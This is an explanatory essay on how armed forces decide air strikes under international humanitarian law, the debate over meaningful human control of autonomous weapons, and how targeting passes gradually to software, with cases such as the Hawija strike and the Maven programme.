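# Human control over targeting and the use of force under the law of armed conflict, and its gradual automation

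## How an attack is decided and what law governs it

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It permits attacks only on certain people and objects, and those who plan and carry out attacks must decide which people and objects qualify. They must also weigh the harm that civilians nearby are likely to suffer and do what they can to reduce it. Armed forces now use software for parts of this work. Some programs search drone video or propose targets for an officer to approve, and some weapons select a target and fire without further approval. A force can come to rely heavily on machines through a series of small changes, none of which looks like the purchase of a new weapon. States, lawyers and soldiers disagree about how much human control the law requires.

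The dispute is hard to understand without knowing how a force decides on an attack, a process that the pilot or gunner who fires joins late.

### One air strike, from first report to damage assessment

Soldiers use "targeting" to mean the whole process of choosing targets, picking a means to deal with each one, acting, and checking the result. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO forces do this, drawing on doctrine, training courses, exercises and talks with more than fifty practitioners. The cycle has six phases: a commander sets objectives; staff develop targets; specialists match each target with a weapon or some non-lethal means and estimate the harm to civilians; the commander approves the targets and assigns them to units; a unit plans and carries out the mission; and analysts assess what the mission achieved. In practice the phases overlap, and staff often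 go back to an earlier one.

In June 2015 the US-led coalition against Islamic State bombed a site in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The strike went badly wrong, and later inquiries produced an unusually full public record of who did what.

It began with intelligence reports, whose origin remains secret. They variously described the site as a car-bomb factory and a weapons cache, according to *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* by US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American military headquarters for the Middle East. Staff nominated the site as a target and compiled a dossier, which CENTCOM later released with the investigation file. The dossier's stated reason for an attack was that Islamic State was building car bombs there to use against Iraqi security forces. It also had a heading for concerns about collateral damage, the military term for incidental harm to civilians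 and civilian objects.

The reviews took four days. On 28 May a working group on target development considered the target, and on 29 May a coordination board validated it. The coalition's commander then approved it at another board, and staff put it on the prioritised target list for an expedited strike. On 31 May the deputy commander for air cleared it for attack on 2 June. These dates come from CENTCOM's summary, written after the event (CENTCOM, 2015).

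Ekelhof reports that staff at these meetings ask whether attacking the target serves the commander's objectives and whether the law and the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when it may use force) permit the attack. They also ask what collateral damage the attack risks and what would happen if they left the target alone. Legal advisers, intelligence staff and operations staff brief the commander. Weapons specialists work out which munition to use and how many, and prepare a collateral damage estimate, which is only a forecast.

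The Netherlands also had a say because it supplied the aircraft. A Dutch representative in the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, known as the "red card holder", could veto any action outside Dutch rules of engagement. The red card holder did not use the veto, although Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, found in a Dutch defence ministry investigation that this person knew the damage might exceed the estimate.

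Dutch F-16s dropped the bombs shortly after midnight, Iraqi time. Munitions inside the factory exploded and wrecked the surrounding neighbourhood. CENTCOM counted 136 buildings destroyed and another 127 severely damaged, and the Dutch government says at least 70 civilians died. Analysts issued a damage update on 5 June, and US investigators re-examined the strike after press reports of mass civilian deaths. On 30 September they concluded that it had probably killed civilians but had complied with the law and the rules of engagement. A Dutch commission of inquiry reported a decade later that the Netherlands had known of the risks when the jets attacked, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

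### Control before AI

No one person made the whole decision to strike Hawija. The pilots released the bombs, but other people had chosen the site, judged it lawful and estimated the damage. The commander approved a target that analysts had found and described for him. According to Ekelhof, "responsibility for critical decisions typically is spread across the entire process", and this was already so before AI was introduced. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told her that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. That is one official's rough figure, but it fits the Hawija record, in which nearly all the work came before take-off.

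Her evidence is limited mostly to Western forces and to deliberate targeting, in which staff have days or months to prepare. When troops in contact with the enemy ask for help, the same steps are shortened to fit the time available, but several people still take part. According to CENTCOM, in one strike on Islamic State snipers in Iraq, a forward air controller prepared the request, a strike cell in Erbil studied the intelligence and the likely presence of civilians, weapons experts chose the munition and its fuse, and an officer with authority over the engagement identified the snipers.

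When many people share a decision, each has a chance to catch a mistake, but each also relies on work that others did earlier, sometimes much earlier. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes a coalition strike on a building that intelligence had identified as temporary housing for Islamic State members and their families. The strike came seven weeks after CENTCOM estimated the collateral damage. By then the Islamic State members appeared to have left, and two other families were moving out to escape the bombing. Nobody in the building survived. People made every decision in this process and it still failed, so the presence of humans at each step is a poor measure of control by itself.

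### The rules on attacks

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims. Most of its targeting rules apply to an "attack", which Article 49 defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. An air-defence crew that shoots down a bomber is therefore carrying out an attack. A strike is one application of force to one target, and a single attack may include several strikes. Compiling a dossier is not an act of violence, but Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which covers the working groups and boards as well as the aircrew.

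Under Article 52, an object is a military objective, and so a lawful target, only if it meets two conditions. It must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. A tank qualifies by its nature. The Hawija factory qualified by its use, if the intelligence was right, and would have stopped qualifying if Islamic State had moved out and left nothing behind.

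Whether an attacker may target a person depends first on whether that person belongs to a party's armed forces. Under Article 43, combatants are the members of those forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. Almost everyone else is a civilian, whom an attacker may target only while that civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Article 41 also forbids attacks on anyone, including a combatant, who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. This applies to people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly show an intention to surrender, or who cannot resist because they are wounded, sick or unconscious, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. They are protected if the attacker recognises their condition or should have recognised it.

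Three principles tell the attacker what to do with these categories:

- **Distinction** (Articles 48, 51 and 52) requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives.
- **Proportionality** (Articles 51 and 57) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
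- **Precautions** (Article 57) require constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means that keep civilian harm down, and the attacking side must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

A separate duty in Article 36 obliges states to review new weapons before using them.

All these duties fall on states and people. Article 48 addresses "the Parties to the conflict", and Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide on an attack. A program cannot obey or break the law, however accurate it is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, concludes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that the humans who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and cannot delegate that determination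 to a machine. Governments take the ICRC's readings seriously but are not bound by them. The harder argument is over how much software may contribute to the assessment before a person has in effect delegated it.

An attacker can be wrong without breaking the law, because the Protocol refers to harm that "may be expected" and advantage "anticipated" when the decision is made. Lawyers therefore ask whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, would have gone ahead. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took this approach in its 2003 trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

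The 70 deaths at Hawija therefore do not prove a violation, but the standard does not excuse everything that goes unexpectedly badly, because warnings count as available information. The coalition was bombing a building because it held explosives, and the Dutch red card holder knew that the estimate might be too low. US investigators still found the strike lawful, though they were judging their own coalition's conduct. Most of what a commander knows comes from staff, so a program that filters intelligence changes the information on which a "reasonable" decision rests.

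The treaty had 175 parties by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States signed it in 1977 and never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Both are still bound by customary international law, which consists of practices that states generally follow because they consider them legally required. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists distinction, proportionality and precautions among its rules. The United States and Israel accept the core of those principles, and Israel's Supreme Court applied distinction and proportionality as custom in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. The United States does not accept every clause of the Protocol as custom, so the exact wording of a duty can matter more for some states than for others.

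Customary law matters even for states that have ratified the Protocol, because the Protocol covers only wars between states and certain wars of national liberation. The coalition at Hawija was fighting an armed group with the Iraqi government's consent, so customary rules on attacks applied to the Dutch pilots too. There is no formal combatant status in wars of this kind, but the ban on attacking civilians who take no direct part in hostilities is the same.

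### Remote control, decision support and autonomy

Public argument about "killer robots" tends to run together three kinds of system that leave people with quite different jobs.

With a remotely controlled weapon, a person chooses the target and triggers each strike from a distance. Ordinary armed drones work this way. The crew may be on another continent and the autopilot may do most of the flying, but people still decide whether to fire.

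A decision support system is software that proposes, ranks or assesses targets for a person who then decides, so its errors do harm only if someone acts on them. It need not be new or sophisticated. Ekelhof notes that, well before the current wave of AI, militaries used a program named DCiDE to estimate collateral damage. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that such software can be used in several phases of the targeting cycle, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage.

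The United States credits these systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026). At Hawija, a single target took five days to go from the working group to the strike, even on the expedited route. Although the first figure is for a whole force and the second for one target, a staff that reviews thousands of targets would need many more people to hold as many meetings on each.

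An article in JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, defends Israel's use of AI in targeting on the ground that its armed forces confine AI to gathering intelligence, early in the life of a target, and that officers and legal advisers check the results later. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examined the reported use of these systems since October 2023 and concluded that they are increasingly used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because if most of targeting is intelligence work, software confined to the intelligence phase is still used where most of the choosing happens. The defence therefore depends on how good the later checks are.

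An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after a person activates it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a general description such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, and applies force when the two match. The user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. The ICRC's definition includes landmines, some loitering munitions (which circle an area before diving on a target) and the close-in guns that protect warships from missiles. None of these needs AI. The definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen.

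These categories depend on how a force is using a system at a given moment, not on the hardware alone. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile system. In manual mode, it detects and selects an incoming target, and an operator decides whether to engage. In "auto-fire" mode, it engages the selected target by itself. A crew can therefore turn decision support into an autonomous weapon by changing a setting, with no new purchase for anyone to review.

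## What human control means and whether existing law requires it

Soldiers and engineers describe the difference between the Patriot's manual and auto-fire modes in terms of a loop that runs from detecting a target to firing at it. A person is *in* the loop if the weapon cannot fire until that person acts. A person is *on* the loop if the weapon fires by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are *out of* the loop if nobody supervises the weapon after activation.

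These terms record where a person sits and little else. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, divide the same ground more finely, into five levels adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts every attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
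4. A program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

At levels 1 to 3 a person is in the loop, though at level 3 that person may only press a key. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, warns that if approval is only a rubber stamp, the system may be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

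There is also disagreement about when humans must exercise control. The Netherlands has favoured a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan the mission, so a weapon that then finds and attacks targets on its own still counts as controlled. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this is too permissive, especially for targets nobody anticipated during planning and in places where civilians live.

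### Three diplomatic formulas

Diplomats have mostly preferred phrases that describe the human role in the use of force and avoid the question of what counts as autonomy. "Meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013 through papers by Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapon reviews. The group wants a legal duty to ensure such control over each individual attack, and a ban on using systems without it. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) lists what this control involves: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the goal, the weapon and the setting; timely human judgement and a chance to intervene; and accountability. The paper describes "meaningful" as a placeholder and says that "sufficient" or "necessary" might do equally well. It sets no threshold because the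 criteria affect one another: a weapon with a broad target profile may need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter running time. Two governments can therefore apply the same criteria to the same weapon and disagree.

A 2012 US Department of Defense directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Because this wording does not mention control, a weapon could comply even if nobody could stop it after launch, provided that the commander knew enough beforehand to judge the attack. The wording also does not specify what level of judgment is appropriate, and for some weapons that level might be low.

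In Geneva, a Group of Governmental Experts discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The Group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" directly after a paragraph limiting the use of these weapons to what IHL allows. The phrase includes both judgement and control but leaves the context undefined. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Group's Chair asked states whether people could exercise such control indirectly, before the system selects a target, and which factors should determine how much control they exercise and when.

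Article 36 (2024) treated an earlier version of the Geneva phrase as interchangeable with its own term. Türkiye, which opposes a binding treaty, accepted the later wording on the understanding that it does not require constant direct control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript of the Group's closing discussions. Both found the phrase acceptable, but that has resolved little of their disagreement. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute part of the success of "meaningful human control" to the same kind of ambiguity.

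### Judgement without control, and control without judgement

Suppose a sergeant supervises a weapon through a screen, where a red symbol marks an object the software has classed as an enemy truck. She can stop the engagement by pressing one key. But she has no picture of the object, does not know what the software measured, and cannot tell whether anyone is standing beside it, so she has no basis for deciding how to use that control.

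A lieutenant has watched a house for three days and knows that four fighters sleep there. He launches a missile at it, and while the missile is in the air, a school bus stops outside the house. He understands what is about to happen but cannot prevent it, because the missile has no data link through which he could redirect or abort it.

The law requires judgement to verify a target and control to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The sergeant has not exercised that judgement, and having a key to press does not make up for it unless somebody else has properly verified the truck. The lieutenant lacks control after launch, which is a more familiar position, since no gunner can recall a shell and the law has always accepted some delay between the last decision and the impact. A delay of thirty seconds leaves little time for the facts to change, but after six hours what he knew at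 launch may be worthless. An autonomous weapon can lengthen the delay, and its user, unlike the lieutenant, does not know which house or vehicle it will strike.

Article 36 focuses on control, without dismissing judgement, because it sees control as how a person's judgement affects what the machine does. Boulanin and colleagues ask for both: the user must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do in the particular setting, and exercise judgement and intent by effectively influencing how it functions in the specific attack. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts an adequate understanding of a system's effects as part of control. By that usage, the sergeant lacks meaningful control, whatever her key can do.

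### The argument that the law already requires human judgement

The ICRC has set out the fullest version of this argument, which starts from the point that duties under IHL bind people. States and armed groups act only through human beings, so a rule affects the battlefield only when somebody applies it. Few governments dispute this. In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2021 SIPRI study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, notes that this agreement concerns human responsibility and leaves human agency open. A person can be responsible for harm without having decided to cause it, as a dog's owner may be when the dog bites someone.

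Article 57 takes the argument further because it requires the people who plan and decide on attacks to do mental work: verifying targets, choosing between means and refraining from certain attacks. The wording has less force for states outside the Protocol. Türkiye, one such state, stated for the record in Geneva that it accepted the Group's text only to the extent of its own obligations, and that it did not concede that the text reflected settled customary law.

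The tests also depend on context and on values. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, although it looks the same before and after. Better sensors and more intelligence might reduce that problem, but they would help less with the proportionality rule, which compares civilian harm with military advantage although the two have no common unit. Even with a perfect forecast of the number of dead, a commander would still have to judge how many are too many. Switzerland called this the application of "evaluative decisions and value judgements" in a 2017 working paper, which Boulanin and colleagues quote.

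The ICRC concludes from this that people must make the legal assessment themselves. That conclusion also requires the premise that a person with a duty of this kind cannot fulfil it by relying on a machine's answer, which does not follow from the other premises. Commanders have long relied on instruments for facts they could not check, and the ICRC accepts that machines may carry out "certain technical tasks". The argument therefore depends heavily on the distinction between a technical task, such as measuring a vehicle's length, and a legal determination, such as classing the vehicle as a military objective. Software that labels vehicles as hostile falls very close to the boundary between the two.

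Even if the argument succeeds, it does not require a person to approve every strike. The ICRC accepts that the user of an autonomous weapon has to make the assessment before activating it. The user must then foresee every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period of its use, and be satisfied that each would be lawful. Nobody can foresee an unlimited number of outcomes, so in practice this requires strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

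This position has wide support among states. The Geneva Group's 2019 report described human judgement as "essential" to ensuring that the use of these weapons complies with the law. In a 2022 joint statement, seventy states stressed that humans must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" for the same purpose.

### The reply that the law requires lawful results

The opposing view is that IHL exists to keep attacks away from civilians and to prevent excessive harm, and that human control is one of several ways to comply. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe this as an "effects-based" reading, under which militaries may use any combination of humans and machines as long as the anticipated or actual effects are lawful. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than a tired gunner, a rule requiring the gunner would lead to more civilian deaths.

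The SIPRI study illustrates an approach that puts effects first with papers that the United States, Israel and Russia submitted in 2020. It places Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom in a middle position, which holds that only people bear the legal duties but that they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines where that makes unlawful harm less likely. Boulanin and colleagues cite the scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher for the view that better technology could remove the legal difficulties, and Maya Brehm for the view that the law itself limits autonomy.

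Governments' general statements about human control are a poor guide to how they read existing law. Russia told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it did "not doubt the necessity of maintaining human control over the machine", and the United Kingdom promised that its weapons would always be under such control. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote both. Neither government said in these statements that existing law requires human control. Türkiye was more careful in the United Nations transcript, where it maintained that references to control and judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". This denies a new duty but leaves open how much Türkiye thinks existing law requires.

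The reply is weakest when it treats results as the whole of the law. An officer who shells a village without checking who is there has still failed to verify the target, even if the shells happen to kill only enemy soldiers. The proportionality rule also depends on what the attacker expected. Defenders of the effects-based reading can accommodate this by relying on anticipated effects, but then they need a person to anticipate them. Boulanin and colleagues cite Schmitt and Thurnher for the technological view, but in the same study also include them among experts who hold that statistical tools cannot replace the proportionality decision.

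Both sides can therefore accept that a person must judge something, but they differ over how specific the judgement must be. The law might require a commander to judge only that a given system, in a given district on a given day, will keep to lawful targets and cause acceptable harm. Or it might require her to judge each individual target, such as a particular truck on a particular street. The answer depends largely on the meaning of "attack". If a whole day's operation were one attack, a single judgement in the morning could cover a hundred strikes. The group Article 36 expects autonomy to encourage such broad readings, which is one reason it wants a new legal duty instead of relying on existing ones. The ICRC opposes these readings and treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, beginning at activation.

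Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac seem right to find that IHL gives no general answer on the type and degree of human involvement it requires. IHL requires human judgement about attacks and enough control to keep that judgement valid until impact, which varies with the weapon and the place. A drafting change in Geneva fits this reading. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the Chair moved the human-control formula from the part of the text on existing obligations to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This suggests that states had not agreed that the formula merely restated the law, although a chair's edit is not a legal ruling.

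### The Martens Clause

Some opponents of autonomous weapons rely on the Martens Clause. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". It first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899, and Article 1 of Additional Protocol I contains a version of it.

The argument is that killing people without human deliberation offends both humanity and conscience. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told a Geneva meeting in 2016 that it reduces human beings to "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". This objection applies to the killing of soldiers as well as civilians, and would still apply however accurate the weapons became. It is hard to answer under an effects-based reading of the law.

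The Martens clause supports a campaign for a new rule on autonomous weapons better than it supports a claim that the rule already exists. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to these weapons, so a sceptic can deny that there is a gap for the clause to fill. The ICRC, as quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, reads the clause as preventing the assumption that whatever the treaties do not prohibit is permitted, but that reading does not settle what is prohibited. Public conscience is also hard to establish. The same study lists 33 states, including Türkiye, that had raised ethical concerns about these weapons. The UN Secretary-General said in 2019 that machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "should be prohibited by international law", which suggests that they are not yet prohibited. The ICRC's recent legal paper leaves the clause out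 and argues from the rules on attacks.

### Control by limits and control by supervision

Whatever the law requires, a force has few practical ways to control a weapon that selects its own targets. Boulanin and colleagues group them into controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on its environment, and control through human–machine interaction. At their 2019 workshop, supporters of both legal readings accepted all three as a minimum. A commander sets most limits on the weapon and its environment before activation, and supervision matters afterwards.

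Limits make the commander's legal judgement more manageable by reducing the number of things that can happen, though she must still make that judgement herself. Restricting targets to a narrow type, such as incoming missiles, excludes most civilian objects. Staff can find out what is in a small area, and a short duration leaves less time for that information to go out of date. A cap on the number of strikes limits the harm if the commander is wrong. She can also declare an exclusion zone at sea, or fence and mark an area on land.

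Supervision lets a person respond to what the planners did not foresee. For that, the supervisor needs a view of the target and its surroundings, enough time to think, and a link that still works when the enemy tries to jam it. It also takes people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to run a group of robots safely:

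N(humans) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need twenty-one. This engineering advice is not binding, and a military that buys autonomous systems to reduce crew numbers will not welcome it. People are also bad at monitoring a reliable machine for long periods, so Boulanin and colleagues do not want human supervision to be the only safeguard.

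**A ship's close-in gun.** A gun such as the American Phalanx fires at missiles moments before they would hit the ship. Its targets are military by nature, and a missile in flight will not turn into a civilian object. The gun covers only the space around the ship. The crew can warn aircraft and vessels away by radio, and can switch off the automatic mode when the danger has passed. An operator can stop the gun but has very little time to do so, so control depends mostly on the limits on its targets, area and period of use. The ICRC sees systems like this as examples of how armed forces already restrict autonomous weapons to help them comply with the law. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who would normally insist on level 1 or 2, suggest that level 4 may be acceptable for defending ships and other crewed sites. The commander's judgement is general, but it covers a narrow range of events. If the ship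 sails into a busy harbour beneath an airport's approach path, the same gun with the same settings is under weaker control, because the crew can no longer keep civilians out of its area.

Suppose a loitering munition circles over a town for two hours, looking for trucks of a type that the enemy uses. It carries one warhead, so it can strike only once. The limits on target type, flight time and search area do much less to protect civilians. Families fleeing the town may drive similar trucks, and a truck that carried ammunition at noon may carry furniture an hour later. A shorter flight or a smaller search area would help, but people would still move through the streets. Changing the target profile to military radars would remove most of the doubt about what the munition hits, but it would not help the commander find out who lives beside the radar.

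So when the munition is over the town, most of the control has to come from supervision. An operator needs live video of the truck and the street, and enough time to call off the dive. If she picks out the truck herself and the munition only follows it, the weapon is under remote control and no longer counts as autonomous on that mission. Most loitering munitions allow some supervision, according to Boulanin and colleagues. If jamming cuts the link, the munition can abandon the attack or continue alone. If it continues, the only control left is the limits the commander set before launch, which were already inadequate.

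On the ICRC's reading, the commander should not launch a munition that would continue alone over the town, because she cannot foresee every strike it might make. A supporter of the effects-based reading would probably agree today, because there is too little evidence that the munition can tell the trucks apart and allow for the people around them. If tests in similar streets one day provided that evidence, the supporter could approve the launch, but the ICRC would still want a person to judge whether the harm was excessive.

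## How control passes to machines step by step

Human control over the ship's gun weakened when the ship sailed into a harbour, although nobody had altered the gun. Armed forces make many changes of that size, which add up. Gradual automation is the transfer of targeting tasks from people to machines in successive steps, none of which has to be a new weapon. A step may be a software update, a different setting, a revised order or a data link between two previously separate computers.

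### Four routes

Engineers can automate a weapon's functions one at a time. An early version of a drone needs a pilot throughout its flight. The next version holds its own course, a later one follows a vehicle the pilot has marked, and an even later one proposes vehicles for the pilot to mark. Each function is useful without the next, and the manufacturer can often add it to the force's existing drones with an update.

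Decision-support software can leave people with less to decide even when the weapon itself doesn't change. An officer still gives the order to strike, but only after software has found the target, gathered the evidence and worked out the options. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that the long debate over autonomous weapons has overshadowed such uses of AI, which may matter more. They are also wary of the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in many cases the software appears to weaken it.

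A force can loosen the conditions under which it uses a system without changing the system or its code. A commander who once cleared a loitering munition to hunt radars over open desert for twenty minutes may, a year later, clear the same munition to hunt trucks over farmland for two hours. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because the change is in an order and armed forces seldom publish such orders.

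The last route is to link separate equipment into a network, which can give a force an autonomous weapon it never bought. Suppose a force owns a drone that films, a program that recognises vehicles in the film, and a rocket launcher that fires at whatever coordinates an operator types in. None of these is an autonomous weapon on its own, but together they become one if engineers send the program's coordinates straight to the launcher and let it fire without an operator.

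There are sound military reasons for most of these steps. Analysts cannot watch all the video, jammers cut radio links, and missiles arrive too fast for a crew to discuss them. Some steps can also help civilians, for instance if software detects a family in footage that nobody had time to watch. So more automation does not always mean less human control, and much depends on how people use the time it saves.

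### An invented example in six steps

This example follows a fictional strike unit in a brigade that is hunting truck-mounted rocket launchers in a district of farms and villages. The unit has armed drones and starts with twelve people who watch the video, write up targets, estimate civilian harm and brief the commander. Over three years, it passes control to machines in six steps.

**Invented example: what people still judge as a strike unit automates**

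| Step | What changes | Judgements a person still makes | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software flags possible launchers in the drone video. | Analysts judge whether each flagged object is a launcher and who is near it. People make every later judgement. | Decision support |
| 2 | The software ranks the candidates and fills in the target file. | Analysts judge whether the file is correct and complete. Staff estimate civilian harm. The commander judges whether the strike is lawful and worthwhile. | Decision support |
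| 3 | The software estimates civilian harm. | Staff judge whether to trust the estimate. The commander judges whether the target is lawful, whether the harm would be excessive and whether to strike. | Decision support |
| 4 | The commander approves targets in lists of forty. | She judges whether the list is acceptable as a whole, and looks separately at any entry she chooses to open. | Decision support |
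| 5 | The system fires at a target unless someone vetoes the strike within a minute. | The commander judges when to switch this mode on. An operator judges whether to stop each strike. | Network; automation inside the weapon |
| 6 | The system fires at anything that matches the launcher profile inside an approved area. | The commander judges in advance whether all such strikes would be lawful, and when to withdraw her approval. | Automation inside the weapon; looser conditions of use |

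The first three steps change the information people work from but leave their authority intact. After step 1, the analysts look mainly where the software points. The software can find launchers but has no category for tents, so the analysts will notice a family camping beside a launcher only if they look beyond the flagged object. At step 2, they check the file instead of writing it, which is less work and gives them fewer chances to notice that something is missing. At step 3, the commander still decides whether the harm would be excessive, but a program now supplies the estimate of that harm. If it predicts two deaths where a careful analyst would have predicted twelve, she can reason soundly and still approve a strike she would otherwise have refused.

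Step 4 needs no new technology. The commander is busy and the files have been good so far, so she starts to approve them together. If she spends an hour on each list, she has ninety seconds per target.

Only at step 5 of the six does the unit have an autonomous weapon system as the ICRC defines one. Striking also becomes the default at this step, so a strike goes ahead even if the operator is distracted, which it would not have done at step 4. At step 6 the commander judges a whole class of possible strikes in advance, as she would with the munition circling over the town, and nobody judges individual launchers.

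An operator at step 5 who handles three strikes a day, with live video of each, could exercise more judgement than a commander at step 4 who approves forty targets in an hour. The sharpest loss of control may therefore not come between steps 4 and 5, as the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" imply.

The unit does not have to take all six steps, or take them in this order, and it could stop permanently at step 3. Going back is harder than stopping. By step 4 the brigade has moved eight of the twelve staff to other work because they had too little to do, so a commander who wants files built by hand again no longer has the analysts to do it.

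### Ukrainian drones that guide themselves at the end

Small attack drones in Ukraine are an example of automation inside the weapon. A pilot steers the drone using the video it sends back, but the connection often fails near the target, where the drone flies low and the enemy's jammers are strongest. Developers have therefore added software to guide the drone over the last stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the software follows its image from frame to frame, and the drone flies into the vehicle even if the connection is lost.

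This drone is still not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the vehicle as the target. The pilot gives up only the chance to call off the attack in the last few seconds, after the link fails.

If the vehicle disappears behind trees and the drone abandons the attack, the pilot's choice has governed everything the drone did. With little new software and no change in its outward appearance, the drone could instead search for the nearest object that resembles the lost vehicle. If it settles on a different one, it has selected its own target.

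Ukrainian drone companies say they leave the final decision to strike to a person because the software is not yet good enough, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Matviyuk, one of the Ukrainians quoted, said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. The companies are describing their own products, and their reason for leaving the decision to a person will weaken as the software improves.

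### Maven, from searching video to planning strikes

The American Maven programme is the best-documented case of gradual automation through decision support. The Pentagon began it in 2017 to search drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan with software that recognised vehicles and people, because the drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

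Maven arrived in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars that draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. When American special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

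In that strike Maven only flagged an object, as the software does at step 1 of the invented example, and a person decided what to do. But the commander would probably never have considered the vehicle if the software had not flagged it.

The number of strikes Maven assisted in those years remains classified. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the software arrived, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. That comparison cannot isolate Maven's effect, because the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

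Over the following years the Pentagon and Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which puts most of the targeting process on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the process from the Pentagon's demonstrations. Computer vision draws a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite video. The user selects it, and the program ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

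Maven is therefore an example of networking as well as decision support. The version that CENTCOM used in 2024 drew on 179 sources of data. Combining them saves a great deal of clerical work. The programme's first director, Drew Cukor, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If they now spent the time saved on analysis, they would understand their targets better.

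An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 suggests that the army has used much of the saving to cut staff instead. With about 20 people, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the American invasion of Iraq. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour. The exercises are good evidence of speed but weaker evidence of rigour, since each of the 20 people covered the work of about a hundred and could hardly have checked as much of it by hand.

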